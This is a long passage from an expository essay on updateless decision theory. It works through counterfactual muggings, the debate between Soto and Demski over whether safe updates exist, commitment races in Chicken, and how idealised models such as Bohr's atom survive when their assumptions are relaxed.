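| The act, after tails | 0 | 0.01 | To refuse | $0 |
| The policy, before the toss | 0.5 | 0.01 | To pay | $4,950 |

Both rows use the same coin, predictor and learning rule. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, which fits the first row. In the second row, the agent behaves as Demski wanted a learner to behave when facing independent coins. It doesn't need to know in advance that Omega is honest, because it sees what each policy earns.

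The same agent behaves differently when Omega reuses one coin. If the coin landed tails, the policy of paying scores 0 every week and refusing scores 0.01, so the agent learns to refuse, as Eventual Learning requires. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have had no reason to prefer refusing. If Omega uses a new digit of pi each week and the agent can't predict it, the policy of paying averages 0.5, as before, and the agent learns to pay. But if Omega picks only digits on which the agent loses, paying always scores 0 and the agent learns to refuse, so this form of the swindle works only for a while.

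### Choices left to the modeller

The learner in the second row pays because the modeller made it commit each week before the toss. If it can reconsider after tails, it faces the decision in the first row and learns to refuse. Its updateless behaviour therefore comes from the description of its options, which the theory of bounded inductive rationality takes as given.

The modeller also has to decide how long each policy lasts. Suppose Omega tosses a coin once every 100 weeks and repeats the mugging each week using the latest result. An agent that chooses a new policy each week knows the result from the second week on, so it learns to pay only in the first week and earns an average of $4,950 per toss. An agent that chooses one policy for all 100 weeks learns to pay throughout and earns an average of $495,000 per toss, but it has only a hundredth as many rounds to learn from. If the coin lands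 tails and Omega never tosses a new one, the agent never sees the benefit of committing to pay, whatever finite length the modeller chooses.

Traps also remain a problem. In the room with the locked door, a hypothesis that recommends going through can keep promising a much larger reward than the agent earns in the room. Coverage requires the agent to test such a hypothesis, so the agent eventually goes through the door, even if it never earns anything again. Its estimates then fall to match its rewards, and it satisfies both conditions from then on. Kosoy avoids this by allowing unrestricted experiments only in mathematics, so the agent's safety in the physical world depends on how good a prior the modeller has given it.

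## The view that no general formal solution exists

Every proposal so far requires the modeller to choose something, such as a prior, a learning delay or a way of dividing up hypotheses. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless choice about logical facts, thinks no theory can remove this choice. His sequence of forum posts, *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness*, examines the problems of combining decision theory and game theory with realistic learning. An agent that updates gains information, but others can exploit how it responds. It can avoid this by refusing to update, but then it has to keep relying on whatever it believed when it stopped.

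### Why the agent can't learn first and decide later

Soto's argument has four steps:

1. Information lets an agent fit its actions to the facts. As long as nobody reacts to how the agent uses it, free information never lowers expected utility, because the agent could always ignore it.
2. Other agents may react, however. If they can predict that an action will depend on some fact, they may be able to turn this to their advantage.
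3. The agent must therefore decide which facts its actions will depend on. If it makes this decision using those facts, others can exploit that dependence too. If it doesn't use them, it is deciding by its prior.
4. A prior that gives the right answer in one world gives the wrong one in another, and no rule can correct for this without relying on further beliefs.

Soto and Demski had hoped to avoid the problem by using logical inductors. Soto reports that their framework left a "free parameter", namely what to update on.

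Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they react to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the agent chooses its policy under its prior and may choose badly.

The same reply applies to a commenter who thought that information should never hurt an agent, since the agent can always act as it would have without the information. The agent can do this, but it must decide when to do so before it uses the information.

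An agent that could foresee every use of a fact would have no problem. Suppose it knew that the trillionth digit of pi would matter only if a quiz host asked for it or Omega offered a mugging on it. It could plan to compute the digit for the host and ignore it for Omega. Soto argues that real agents rarely know in advance which situations they will face, or even which facts they could learn.

Infinitely many theories lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing. They don't form a single scale, because one agent might update on coins but not on digits of pi, while another does the reverse. Soto holds that only the completely updateless agent is dynamically stable, by which he means that it never gains from being able to commit itself.

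A commenter pointed out that philosophers already have a theory, called sophisticated choice, in which agents foresee their own later decisions and plan around them. Such an agent never abandons a plan, yet it refuses to pay Omega. Soto uses a stricter sense of stability, which the commenter suspected begs the question. The suspicion is partly right, because someone who sees nothing wrong with refusing Omega can update on everything and feel no dilemma. Soto says Daniel Herrmann recommends this approach. The trade-off matters to people who also want the gains from commitment.

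### One bit and two worlds

A small model makes the trade-off exact. An agent sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then presses a button marked 0 or 1. It gets $100 if the button matches the bit. In world A, nothing else happens. In world B, a rival who can predict the agent then takes $250 from it if its choice depends on the bit. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in when it chooses.

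| Policy | Average result in world A | Average result in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bit | $100 | −$150 |
| Ignore the bit and press 0 | $50 | $50 |

Let w be the prior probability of world A. Using the bit is worth

100w − 150(1 − w) = 250w − 150

dollars, and ignoring it is worth $50, so using it pays when w is above 0.8. More generally, if using a piece of information gains g in one world and costs ℓ in the other, it pays when

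w > ℓ/(g + ℓ).

The game of Chicken against a predictor fits this formula. Responding to his move leaves Alice 9 better off against a crazy predictor and 1 worse off against a normal one, which gives the threshold of 1/10 found earlier.

No rule can make the best choice in both worlds. Since the agent has the same evidence in each, any rule must have it use the bit with the same probability d. Compared with the best policy for each world, it then loses on average

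world A: 50(1 − d);

world B: 200d.

These can't both be zero. At d = 1/5 both are $40, and any other value of d makes one of them larger. This assumes that the rival can also predict any random draw the agent makes. The room with the locked door led to a similar result, but here the danger comes from someone reacting to the agent's policy rather than from a fact about the building.

A clue would help only if the agent could trust it. Suppose a light is green in world A and red in world B. An agent that uses the bit only when the light is green does as well as possible in both. Now suppose there is also a world C, where the light is green and the rival takes $250 from anyone who uses the bit. The agent should then use the bit when the light is green only if its prior probability for A is more than four times its prior probability for C. Further clues could separate A from C, but for each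 one we can describe another world in which relying on it is a mistake.

The model gives the rival perfect foresight, which matters a lot. One of Soto's commenters argued that an agent can make itself very expensive to predict, for instance by letting quantum random numbers or obscure memories affect its choices. If the rival detects the use of the bit only with probability a, using it pays when

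250a(1 − w) < 50.

At a = 0.5, the agent needs w above 0.6, and when a is below 0.2, it should use the bit whatever its prior. But an unpredictable agent loses the benefits of predictability, because Omega has no reason to pay an agent whose response it can't foresee.

### Commitment races

Soto thinks that counterfactual muggings will be rare in practice but that bargaining between agents creates equivalent problems all the time. His main example is a game of Chicken between two players who can reason about each other. Each can either commit early to not swerving or wait and think. A player who waits and finds that the other has committed will swerve.

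With the earlier payoffs, a crash costs each player 10, and a player who swerves while the other dares loses 1. Suppose that two players who both wait toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average of −0.5 each. If a player thinks the other will commit with probability r, the two choices are worth

commit: −10r;

wait: −r − 0.5(1 − r) = −0.5 − 0.5r.

Committing looks better whenever r is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent. If two players are each at least 95 per cent sure that the other will wait, they will both commit and crash.

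Players might correct their beliefs by thinking longer, but this delays their commitment. Thinking about an opponent also amounts to roughly simulating them, and it may show that they have already committed, leaving giving way as the only sensible response. Soto imagines a player who realises this halfway through reasoning about the game and commits at once, before it can learn that its opponent has done so. Each player then tries to commit before the other, and knows less when it does. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* starts from the same concern.

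In this model, the damage comes from bad beliefs rather than from early commitment itself. If each player commits with probability 1/19 and both know this, each gets about −0.53 on average, only slightly worse than −0.5. Soto accepts that most strategic thinking may be safe, and that most agents may notice this. He worries about an agent that discovers the race early, while its opinions on important subjects are still wild.

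Another commenter couldn't see how updateless agents could race to commit, because each agent's decision is a mathematical fact about its algorithm, and the time it takes to discover that fact doesn't make either decision come first. Soto answered that neither agent knows the fact while it is still thinking. An agent has no reason to hurry if it believes the other's choice is unrelated to its own, but if it thinks the other will simulate it and respond, committing after very little thought can look like the best move.

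A third commenter's proposed solution was for players to first offer a fair arrangement, such as the coin toss, and then make anyone who bullies them worse off than if he had accepted it. If Alice's opponent has committed to daring, she can dare back with probability q, which gives him −10q on average. If q is above 1/20, he would have done better with the coin toss. At q = 1/20, Alice gets −1.45 on average, instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving.

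This works against opponents who respond to incentives. Compared with always swerving, the threat gains Alice 0.5 against them and loses her 0.45 against everyone else, so it is better only if fewer than about 53 per cent of her opponents ignore incentives. She has to estimate that share before she plays. Soto added that people may disagree about what is fair. A player who thinks an even split is unfair might punish Alice for insisting on it, and she would punish him in return.

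Soto was originally arguing against the claim that superintelligent AI systems will avoid such conflicts because they will be updateless. Yudkowsky expects them to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at the board game Go, whereas beating a copy of oneself gets no easier as one improves. Better reasoners will find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also subtler ways to take a larger share. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or reliably reach efficient agreements without commitment races.

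It is also unclear whether an agent that commits early would last longer than one that updates. Soto compares the agent that commits early to a gambler who stakes everything whenever the expected return is positive and is eventually ruined. An updating agent avoids such disasters, but it may lose most of its resources to opponents who bully it.

### The exchange about safe updates

Demski proposed in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent should update on which prior is correct but stay updateless about ordinary matters such as Omega's coin. A commenter who argued much as Soto does denied that this makes the update safe, because which beliefs an agent endorses is another fact about the world, and somebody could punish the agent for responding to it. The commenter said that nobody can separate safe updates from unsafe ones in full generality without knowing the world in advance. On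 this view, an agent that changes its prior after noticing that it is losing to Omega has stopped being updateless and gives up the strategic gains.

Demski replied that he was willing to assume that such punishment doesn't occur when proving results, provided the resulting theory still behaved "somewhat sanely" where the assumption fails. He also thought that repetition allows a compromise in which the agent could pay Omega a limited number of times, or in some fraction of the rounds. This would get the agent part of the gain from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch.

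The commenter compared this to having five cakes, where one can eat some and keep the others but can't do both with any single cake. In each round, the agent must still choose between responding to what it knows and honouring its prior. Demski couldn't see the disagreement, since one can eat some cakes and keep others even if nobody can both eat and keep the same cake. He added that one could even divide a single cake by choosing at random.

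In the single-coin repetition, both are right. With the weekly discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stops paying after 69 weeks gets about half of what paying forever is worth under the prior and, after tails, avoids about half of what paying forever would cost. Paying at random half the time would do the same. Stopping later raises the first share and lowers the second by the same amount, so the agent can't increase both.

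Soto thinks real agents work much like Demski's policy selection, with a slow reasoner choosing policies that a faster one follows for long stretches. The slow reasoner also learns, so it eventually recommends a different policy. In Soto's view, any problem this method can't solve is unsolvable in principle. A commenter preferred to describe the method in terms of order, where the agent first chooses a policy without using a fact it already knows, then can immediately apply the policy to that fact. Being updateless therefore needn't delay learning, though the agent still can't use the fact to choose the policy.

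### When repetition does remove the trade-off

An agent can use what it learns in one round to choose better in the next. This favours Demski, and the image of separate cakes leaves it out. Suppose the button game lasts 100 rounds, with a new bit each time, in a world that is either A or B throughout. An agent can test the rival by using the first bit. If it loses $250, it ignores the bits from then on, and otherwise it keeps using them.

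The result depends on what the rival in world B objects to. A lenient rival judges each round separately. A strict rival takes $250 every round from any agent whose policy would use a bit in at least one possible course of the game.

| Policy for 100 rounds | World A | World B, lenient rival | World B, strict rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignore the bits | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Always use the bits | $10,000 | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
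| Test one bit, then adapt | $10,000 | $4,800 | −$15,050 |

Against the lenient rival, the test costs $200 once, and the agent otherwise does as well as if it had known from the start which world it was in. Testing is better than always ignoring the bits if world A's prior probability is above about 4 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in a single round. The prior matters less as the game gets longer, so repetition does much more here than divide a fixed total between rounds.

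The strict rival takes away this advantage. It fines the agent again even if the agent stops using the bits after the first fine, so the agent may as well resume using them. The threshold goes back to about 80 per cent, and a longer game doesn't lower it. The losses from a single round also return. Whatever rule the agent follows and however many rounds there are, it falls short by an average of at least $40 a round in either world A or the strict version of world B.

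The answer therefore depends on whether the punishment for updating in one round can spread to the others. The commenter's claim covers worlds where it spreads without limit, while Demski's covers repeated problems where the agent can change course without losing too much. The two claims conflict only if Demski's theory is supposed to work in every world, and he said he was willing to assume otherwise.

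### What a theorem would have to state

Soto and the commenter argue informally. Proving their claim would require fixing a class of worlds and showing that every test for safe updates fails by some minimum amount in at least one of them. The bound of $40 a round is a result of this kind, but a weak one, because the class includes a rival designed to defeat any agent that learns. With no limit on the worlds, a similar proof would work against refusing to update, since a different rival could punish that. A stronger theorem would show that the worlds where tests fail can't be excluded, for example because any class that contains ordinary counterfactual muggings must also contain strict rivals. Nobody in the exchange offered such a proof.

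A theorem supporting Demski's view would need a class of worlds that includes muggings with fresh coins and limits how far a punishment can spread between rounds. It would have to show that a specific decision rule's average shortfall tends to zero throughout the class, or at least that the rule secures a stated share of both gains. Soto describes Diffractor's work as an attempt at this, since it assumes that there isn't too much information that would harm an agent who learned it.

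Demski's phrase "somewhat sanely" also needs a definition, which could be a limit on what the agent loses when the assumption about punishment is false. In the button game, that loss is $20,050. If world A has a prior probability of one half, testing a bit is worth the risk only if the strict rival has a probability below about 12 per cent. The agent can't check that probability by experiment, because the strict rival punishes the experiment.

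Open-minded updatelessness, which leaves some questions to be settled by later thought, also meets this difficulty. Soto regards it as a way to find partial commitments that look good by our present prior, not as an escape from the trade-off. A commenter defended it by arguing that if the agent has specific reasons to expect punishment for open-mindedness, the theory can recommend closing one's mind, and that without such reasons, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. This is a reasonable way to act under ignorance, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a punishment the agent hasn't thought of.

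## Whether idealised models stay useful when assumptions are relaxed

If no general solution exists, researchers have to decide what to work on instead. Soto and Demski argued about this in the comments under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, which appeared in August 2024. The commenter who compared updateless choice to having five cakes was Soto himself, according to *All of Martín Soto's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his remarks on LessWrong. He thought researchers should turn from the "formalism" to the "content", meaning the priors humans actually have and the environment they live in. He suggested three kinds of work:

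- finding reliable and safe ways to get information from people, which would make the first stage of training a language model a form of safety work;
- studying which actions and lines of reasoning are likely to lead to traps under various assumptions, though this research might itself run into one;
- collecting facts about the physical world that give even a weak indication of which moves are safe.

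Demski answered that such work helps people deal with particular problems, whereas he wants to know which AI designs people should build, and especially which would tile. Soto thought such a theory would amount to advice for every designer in every environment, and he doubted that any exists. He expected to learn more from messier methods and repeated attempts about what people should build in their actual situation.

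Demski took Soto's point to be that theory always needs simplifying assumptions. He agreed, but thought that researchers can make the assumptions steadily more realistic and that the "essential picture" often survives. His examples were that Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity make mostly the same predictions in practice, and that Kolmogorov's axioms vindicated much of the earlier work on probability.

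### Newton and Kolmogorov

Newton described gravity as a force that acts instantly at any distance. Einstein's general relativity (1915) replaced that force with the curvature of space and time, yet the two theories predict almost the same motion for slow objects in weak gravity. Even for Mercury, the planet nearest the Sun, their predictions of how far the orbit itself turns differ by only 43 arcseconds a century, less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet travels in that time.

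Demski may mean the verdicts when he refers to the essential picture, in which case a better decision theory should still recommend paying in a single mugging by an honest Omega. He may instead mean the explanation, that an agent should evaluate policies with a fixed prior, but Newton's example gives little reason to expect a better theory to keep it.

Newton's theory also had two centuries of evidence behind it before Einstein replaced it. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Any successor had to reproduce results like this. UDT has no comparable record. Simulating a million muggings can confirm that agents who pay earn more on average, but this only checks arithmetic that people who refuse to pay already accept. The other evidence is what people think agents should do in particular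 cases, and they disagree about the single-coin repetition.

Kolmogorov's axioms (1933) require that probabilities are never negative, that they add up to 1 over all possibilities, and that the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Much older results follow easily from these axioms. In 1654, for example, Pascal and Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes when players abandon a game early. If each round is fair and one player needs one more win while the other needs two, the first should get three quarters.

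Kolmogorov gave exact foundations to probability calculations that gamblers and insurers had long been able to check against dice and records of deaths. This was a different kind of progress from making assumptions more realistic. His example supports turning pseudo-formal proposals into formal ones, but it doesn't show that a result for a simplified world will hold in a more complicated one.

Kolmogorov's axioms also leave the user to specify a probability distribution. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. He got 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how he chose the chord. Under the axioms, the question has no single answer until someone specifies the distribution of chords. A fully formal UDT might similarly make it clear that someone has to choose a prior.

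### Two kinds of simplification in one atom

Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom is a closer comparison, because physicists relaxed its assumptions one at a time. The philosopher Ernan McMullin used it in 1985 to explain what he called Galilean idealisation, in which scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and then gradually put the complications back. Luo and Chua (2026) return to this example in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*.

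In 1913, Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed in place, ignored relativity and assumed that an orbiting electron gives off no radiation. From these assumptions he calculated a value close to the measured one for the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, which gave more accurate energy levels and predicted small splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines. His version reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves slowly compared with light. Letting the nucleus move changes the Rydberg constant by only about one part in 1,800. Bohr's result therefore didn't depend on ignoring relativity or fixing the nucleus in place.

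The assumption about radiation is different, because Bohr's atom is stable only if the orbiting electron doesn't radiate at all. Under classical physics, the electron radiates away its energy and spirals into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. If it radiated a thousand times more weakly, it would still spiral in, only later. Physicists couldn't correct this by adding a small term to the model, and eventually replaced the model with quantum mechanics.

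Mathematicians make a similar distinction between regular and singular problems. Let ε be a small positive number. The equation x² + εx − 1 = 0 has roots close to 1 and −1, which are its roots when ε is zero. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 also has a root close to 1, but its other root is near −1/ε, or about −1,001 when ε is 0.001. That root disappears when ε is zero. Setting ε to zero therefore gives a good approximation for the first equation, which is regular, but loses a solution of the second, which is singular.

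Some philosophers think McMullin's approach requires returning to a complete description of the system, and object that scientists don't work this way. Luo and Chua agree that this demand would be unrealistic, but they think a weaker check is enough. On their view, relaxing one assumption can justify using a model within a limited range, even if other false assumptions remain. Sommerfeld's version, for example, still treated the proton as having no internal structure. Their view supports Demski's step-by-step approach, provided that the steps are possible.

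Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, are less optimistic. Using examples from economics, they argue that modellers often can't just put back what they left out. The missing factors may be too numerous to list, or may depend on one another, so that adding them changes the parts already in the model. They also cite Robert Batterman's observation that it is paradoxical to justify an idealisation by saying that somebody will remove it later. This is a fair criticism of Demski's argument, since hoping to weaken a theorem's assumptions later doesn't make the theorem more relevant to real agents now. Physicists could at least compare the results of Bohr's model with measurements while they worked on improving it.

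The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued that false models can also lead to truer ones, partly because the way a model fails can show what it left out. Classic UDT has been useful in this way, since Demski's work on learning and bargaining began from cases where it seemed to go wrong. Michael Weisberg has defended robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with a common core but different simplifications. If all the models give the same result, that result probably comes from the core and not from any one simplification.

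### How reliable Omega has to be

The counterfactual mugging is simple enough to test in this way. Suppose that Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. After heads, a payer receives the $10,000 with probability q and a refuser receives it with probability 1 − q. The two policies are worth

pay: 0.5 × 10,000q − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000q − 50;

refuse: 0.5 × 10,000(1 − q) = 5,000 − 5,000q.

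Paying is better when q exceeds 0.505, so Omega only has to be slightly better than chance. If Omega is always right but the coin lands heads with probability p, paying is better when p exceeds 1/101, as with the digit of pi. If we relax both assumptions together, the agent should pay when

10,000p · (2q − 1) > 100 · (1 − p).

| Probability of heads | Accuracy above which paying is better |
|---|---|
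| 1/2 | 50.5% |
| 1/10 | 54.5% |
| 1/20 | 59.5% |
| 1/50 | 74.5% |
| 1/101 | None (at 100% the two policies tie) |

Omega might also keep its promise to hand over the prize only with probability h, in which case the left-hand side is multiplied by h. With a fair coin, the condition becomes h(2q − 1) > 0.01. Even if Omega is right only 55 per cent of the time and keeps its promise one time in five, paying is the better policy under the prior.

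The philosopher Lawrence Sklar calls these controllable idealisations. Knuuttila and Morgan explain that, in such cases, scientists can use theory to work out how far the simplified result will differ from the real one. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who defended simplified models in evolutionary biology, offer a related test. As *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes it, an idealisation is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value.

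By that test, assuming perfect accuracy is not harmless. At q = 0.6, paying is worth $2,950 instead of $4,950, but refusing is worth only $2,000, so the agent should still pay. For a theory of choice, preserving the ranking of the policies usually matters more than preserving their exact values.

However, Omega's overall accuracy can be high without making paying the better policy. Let a be the probability that Omega expects a payer to pay, and b the probability that it expects a refuser to pay. With a fair coin, paying is better when a − b exceeds 0.01. Suppose that 99 per cent of people would pay and Omega simply predicts that everybody will. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but a and b are both 1, so refusers get the prize too. Refusing then has an expected value of $5,000, and paying $4,950. Paying can still be better when Omega makes many errors, provided its predictions respond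 to the agent's policy. An agent that learns about Omega from its track record therefore needs separate data on how it treated payers and refusers.

The assumption that every dollar is worth the same can also be harmless in one problem and crucial in another. Suppose the agent instead has logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. If it starts with W dollars, it pays in a single mugging when

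(W + 10,000) · (W − 100) > W²,

which is true whenever W is above about $101. Almost anyone who can afford the payment should make it. But in the single-coin repetition, if the agent has no other income and cares about its final wealth, it stops after giving away 49.5 per cent of its savings. With $100,000 it pays for 495 weeks, or about nine and a half years. An agent with linear utility pays forever.

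The case for paying in a one-off mugging doesn't depend on a perfect predictor, a fair coin or linear utility. This answers a common suspicion about such thought experiments, but it doesn't show that the updateless agent is right. An updateful agent's refusal is even more robust, because once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 whatever the values of p, q and h. The two agents disagree about whether to compare policies under the prior, and robustness analysis can't settle that here because every variation above assumes that comparison.

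### Assumptions that carry the result

Relaxing other assumptions changes the results much more. If the prior includes distant beings who reward refusal generously enough, as in Lizard World, a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega, however accurate Omega's predictions are. An agent using Geometric UDT pays if it treats the whole game as one hypothesis, but refuses if it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses. If an agent's later choices will correlate with different things than its present choices do, it may prefer a successor that isn't updateless.

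Distant rewards affect the decision only above some threshold, so a small reward from very improbable beings changes nothing. But while people can count Omega's correct predictions and the coin's heads, nobody on Earth can observe what the lizards pay. If rewards have no upper limit, a large enough one changes the decision at any probability above zero. An agent that gives the lizards no probability pays Omega, but, as with the equation with the missing root, this doesn't tell us what an agent that gives them a tiny probability will do.

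The same thing happens when an agent evaluates an action it almost certainly won't take. Suppose an action gains $100 for a healthy agent but loses $50 for a damaged one. The agent might take the action deliberately, with probability d, or because of damage, with probability e. Conditional on the action, its expected value is

(100d − 50e) / (d + e).

If d is a thousand times as large as e, this is about $99.85. If e is a thousand times as large as d, it is about −$49.85. Both results hold however small the two probabilities are, because only their ratio matters. An idealised agent that is certain not to take the action has d = e = 0, and more realistic agents don't approach a single value as they near that certainty. More precise probabilities won't help unless we also know why the agent might take the action.

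Sometimes a more realistic assumption makes a problem easier. Kosoy's theorem covers Transparent Newcomb if Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, however rarely, but not if Omega is perfect. This helps Demski's case, because the idealisation caused the difficulty here.

### What counts as behaving sanely

Demski told Soto that a theory should still behave "somewhat sanely" where its assumptions fail. He described a similar standard in another exchange under his essay, with a commenter who cited Finnveden's example of Alice and Bob. Demski thought a tiling theorem could exclude the example by assuming that an agent's later action correlates with the same things as an earlier decision to force that action.

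The commenter agreed but considered this a big assumption and wouldn't rely on it in practice. Suppose someone decides whether to program an AI to take a certain action, and a thousand years later the AI, by then a superintelligence, decides whether to take it. The commenter expected the programmer's decision to correlate mostly with the decisions of other humans and evolved species, and the AI's decision to correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences.

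Demski replied that he sees such assumptions as part of a sanity check. Proving a theorem under them shows that a decision theory works in an easier case. Researchers should then worry about how restrictive the assumptions are, and check that the theory is at least somewhat reasonable when they don't hold. If UDT doesn't tile without the assumption, but a UDT agent still chooses its successor reasonably for its situation, he would count that as a success. He would prefer a more general theory that tiles under weaker assumptions, and thinks UDT may well need to be generalised.

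The single mugging meets this standard. If the agent pays because it believes Omega is perfect, the mistake costs $50 on average when Omega's predictions are no better than chance, and $100 when the coin can't land heads. The mistake can cost more only if Omega tends to favour refusers, in which case it can cost up to $5,050.

The tiling theorem for UDT1 weakens gradually as its fairness condition is relaxed. The proof uses the condition only once, to equate the value of a self-modifying action with that of its sham and the forced response. If the first value can exceed the second by at most δ, the agent can gain at most δ by modifying itself. In Finnveden's example, the two values are $5 and $0, so δ is $5, but Alice gains only $1 by launching the defector. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful. It would be more useful if an agent's earlier and later correlations nearly matched,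 which the commenter doubted.

It is harder to say whether Alice behaves sanely. Launching the defector is her best choice under her prior, but if Bob reasons the same way, both end up worse off. Similarly, a UDT agent that refuses Omega for the lizards' sake acts sensibly under its prior, but anyone who knows the agent is on Earth would consider the refusal wasteful. Demski's standard is incomplete until he says whose probabilities to use when judging the agent. That choice is very close to the one Soto thinks no theory can make.

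### What would support each side

Demski's position would be much stronger if somebody proved that, in repeated problems, the agent's loss grows only gradually as the assumptions become less accurate. The proof would have to cover the assumptions the verdict depends on, such as the limit on distant entanglements. Another result allowing for Omega's errors would add little. The position would also be stronger if several ways of weakening the same assumption led to the same recommendation. The fairness assumption would look more reasonable if researchers modified real decision-making programs and found that their choices still correlated with much the same things.

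His position would be weaker if relaxing an assumption always required adding another chosen for that particular problem, or if the recommended policy kept changing as the models became more realistic. A proof that theorists can't reasonably exclude the strict rival would weaken it even more.

Soto's alternative also needs evidence. It would gain support if people studying real environments found a way to recognise harmful information that also worked in situations they hadn't studied. So far he has described a research programme but has not reported results from it. Less formal methods also rely on assumptions. Someone who concludes from experience that a kind of information is safe assumes that future predictors will behave like past ones. That assumption would be false if a rival waited before punishing anyone.

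Trial and error also works best when mistakes do little harm, but Soto is most worried about commitments made too early and traps that nobody can escape. To decide which experiments are safe enough to try, his researchers would need some idea of how large a mistake could be. In the mugging, they can calculate this and then observe whether Omega is accurate enough. They can do neither for the lizards, because nobody can observe the lizards' rewards and the theory sets no limit on how large those rewards might be.
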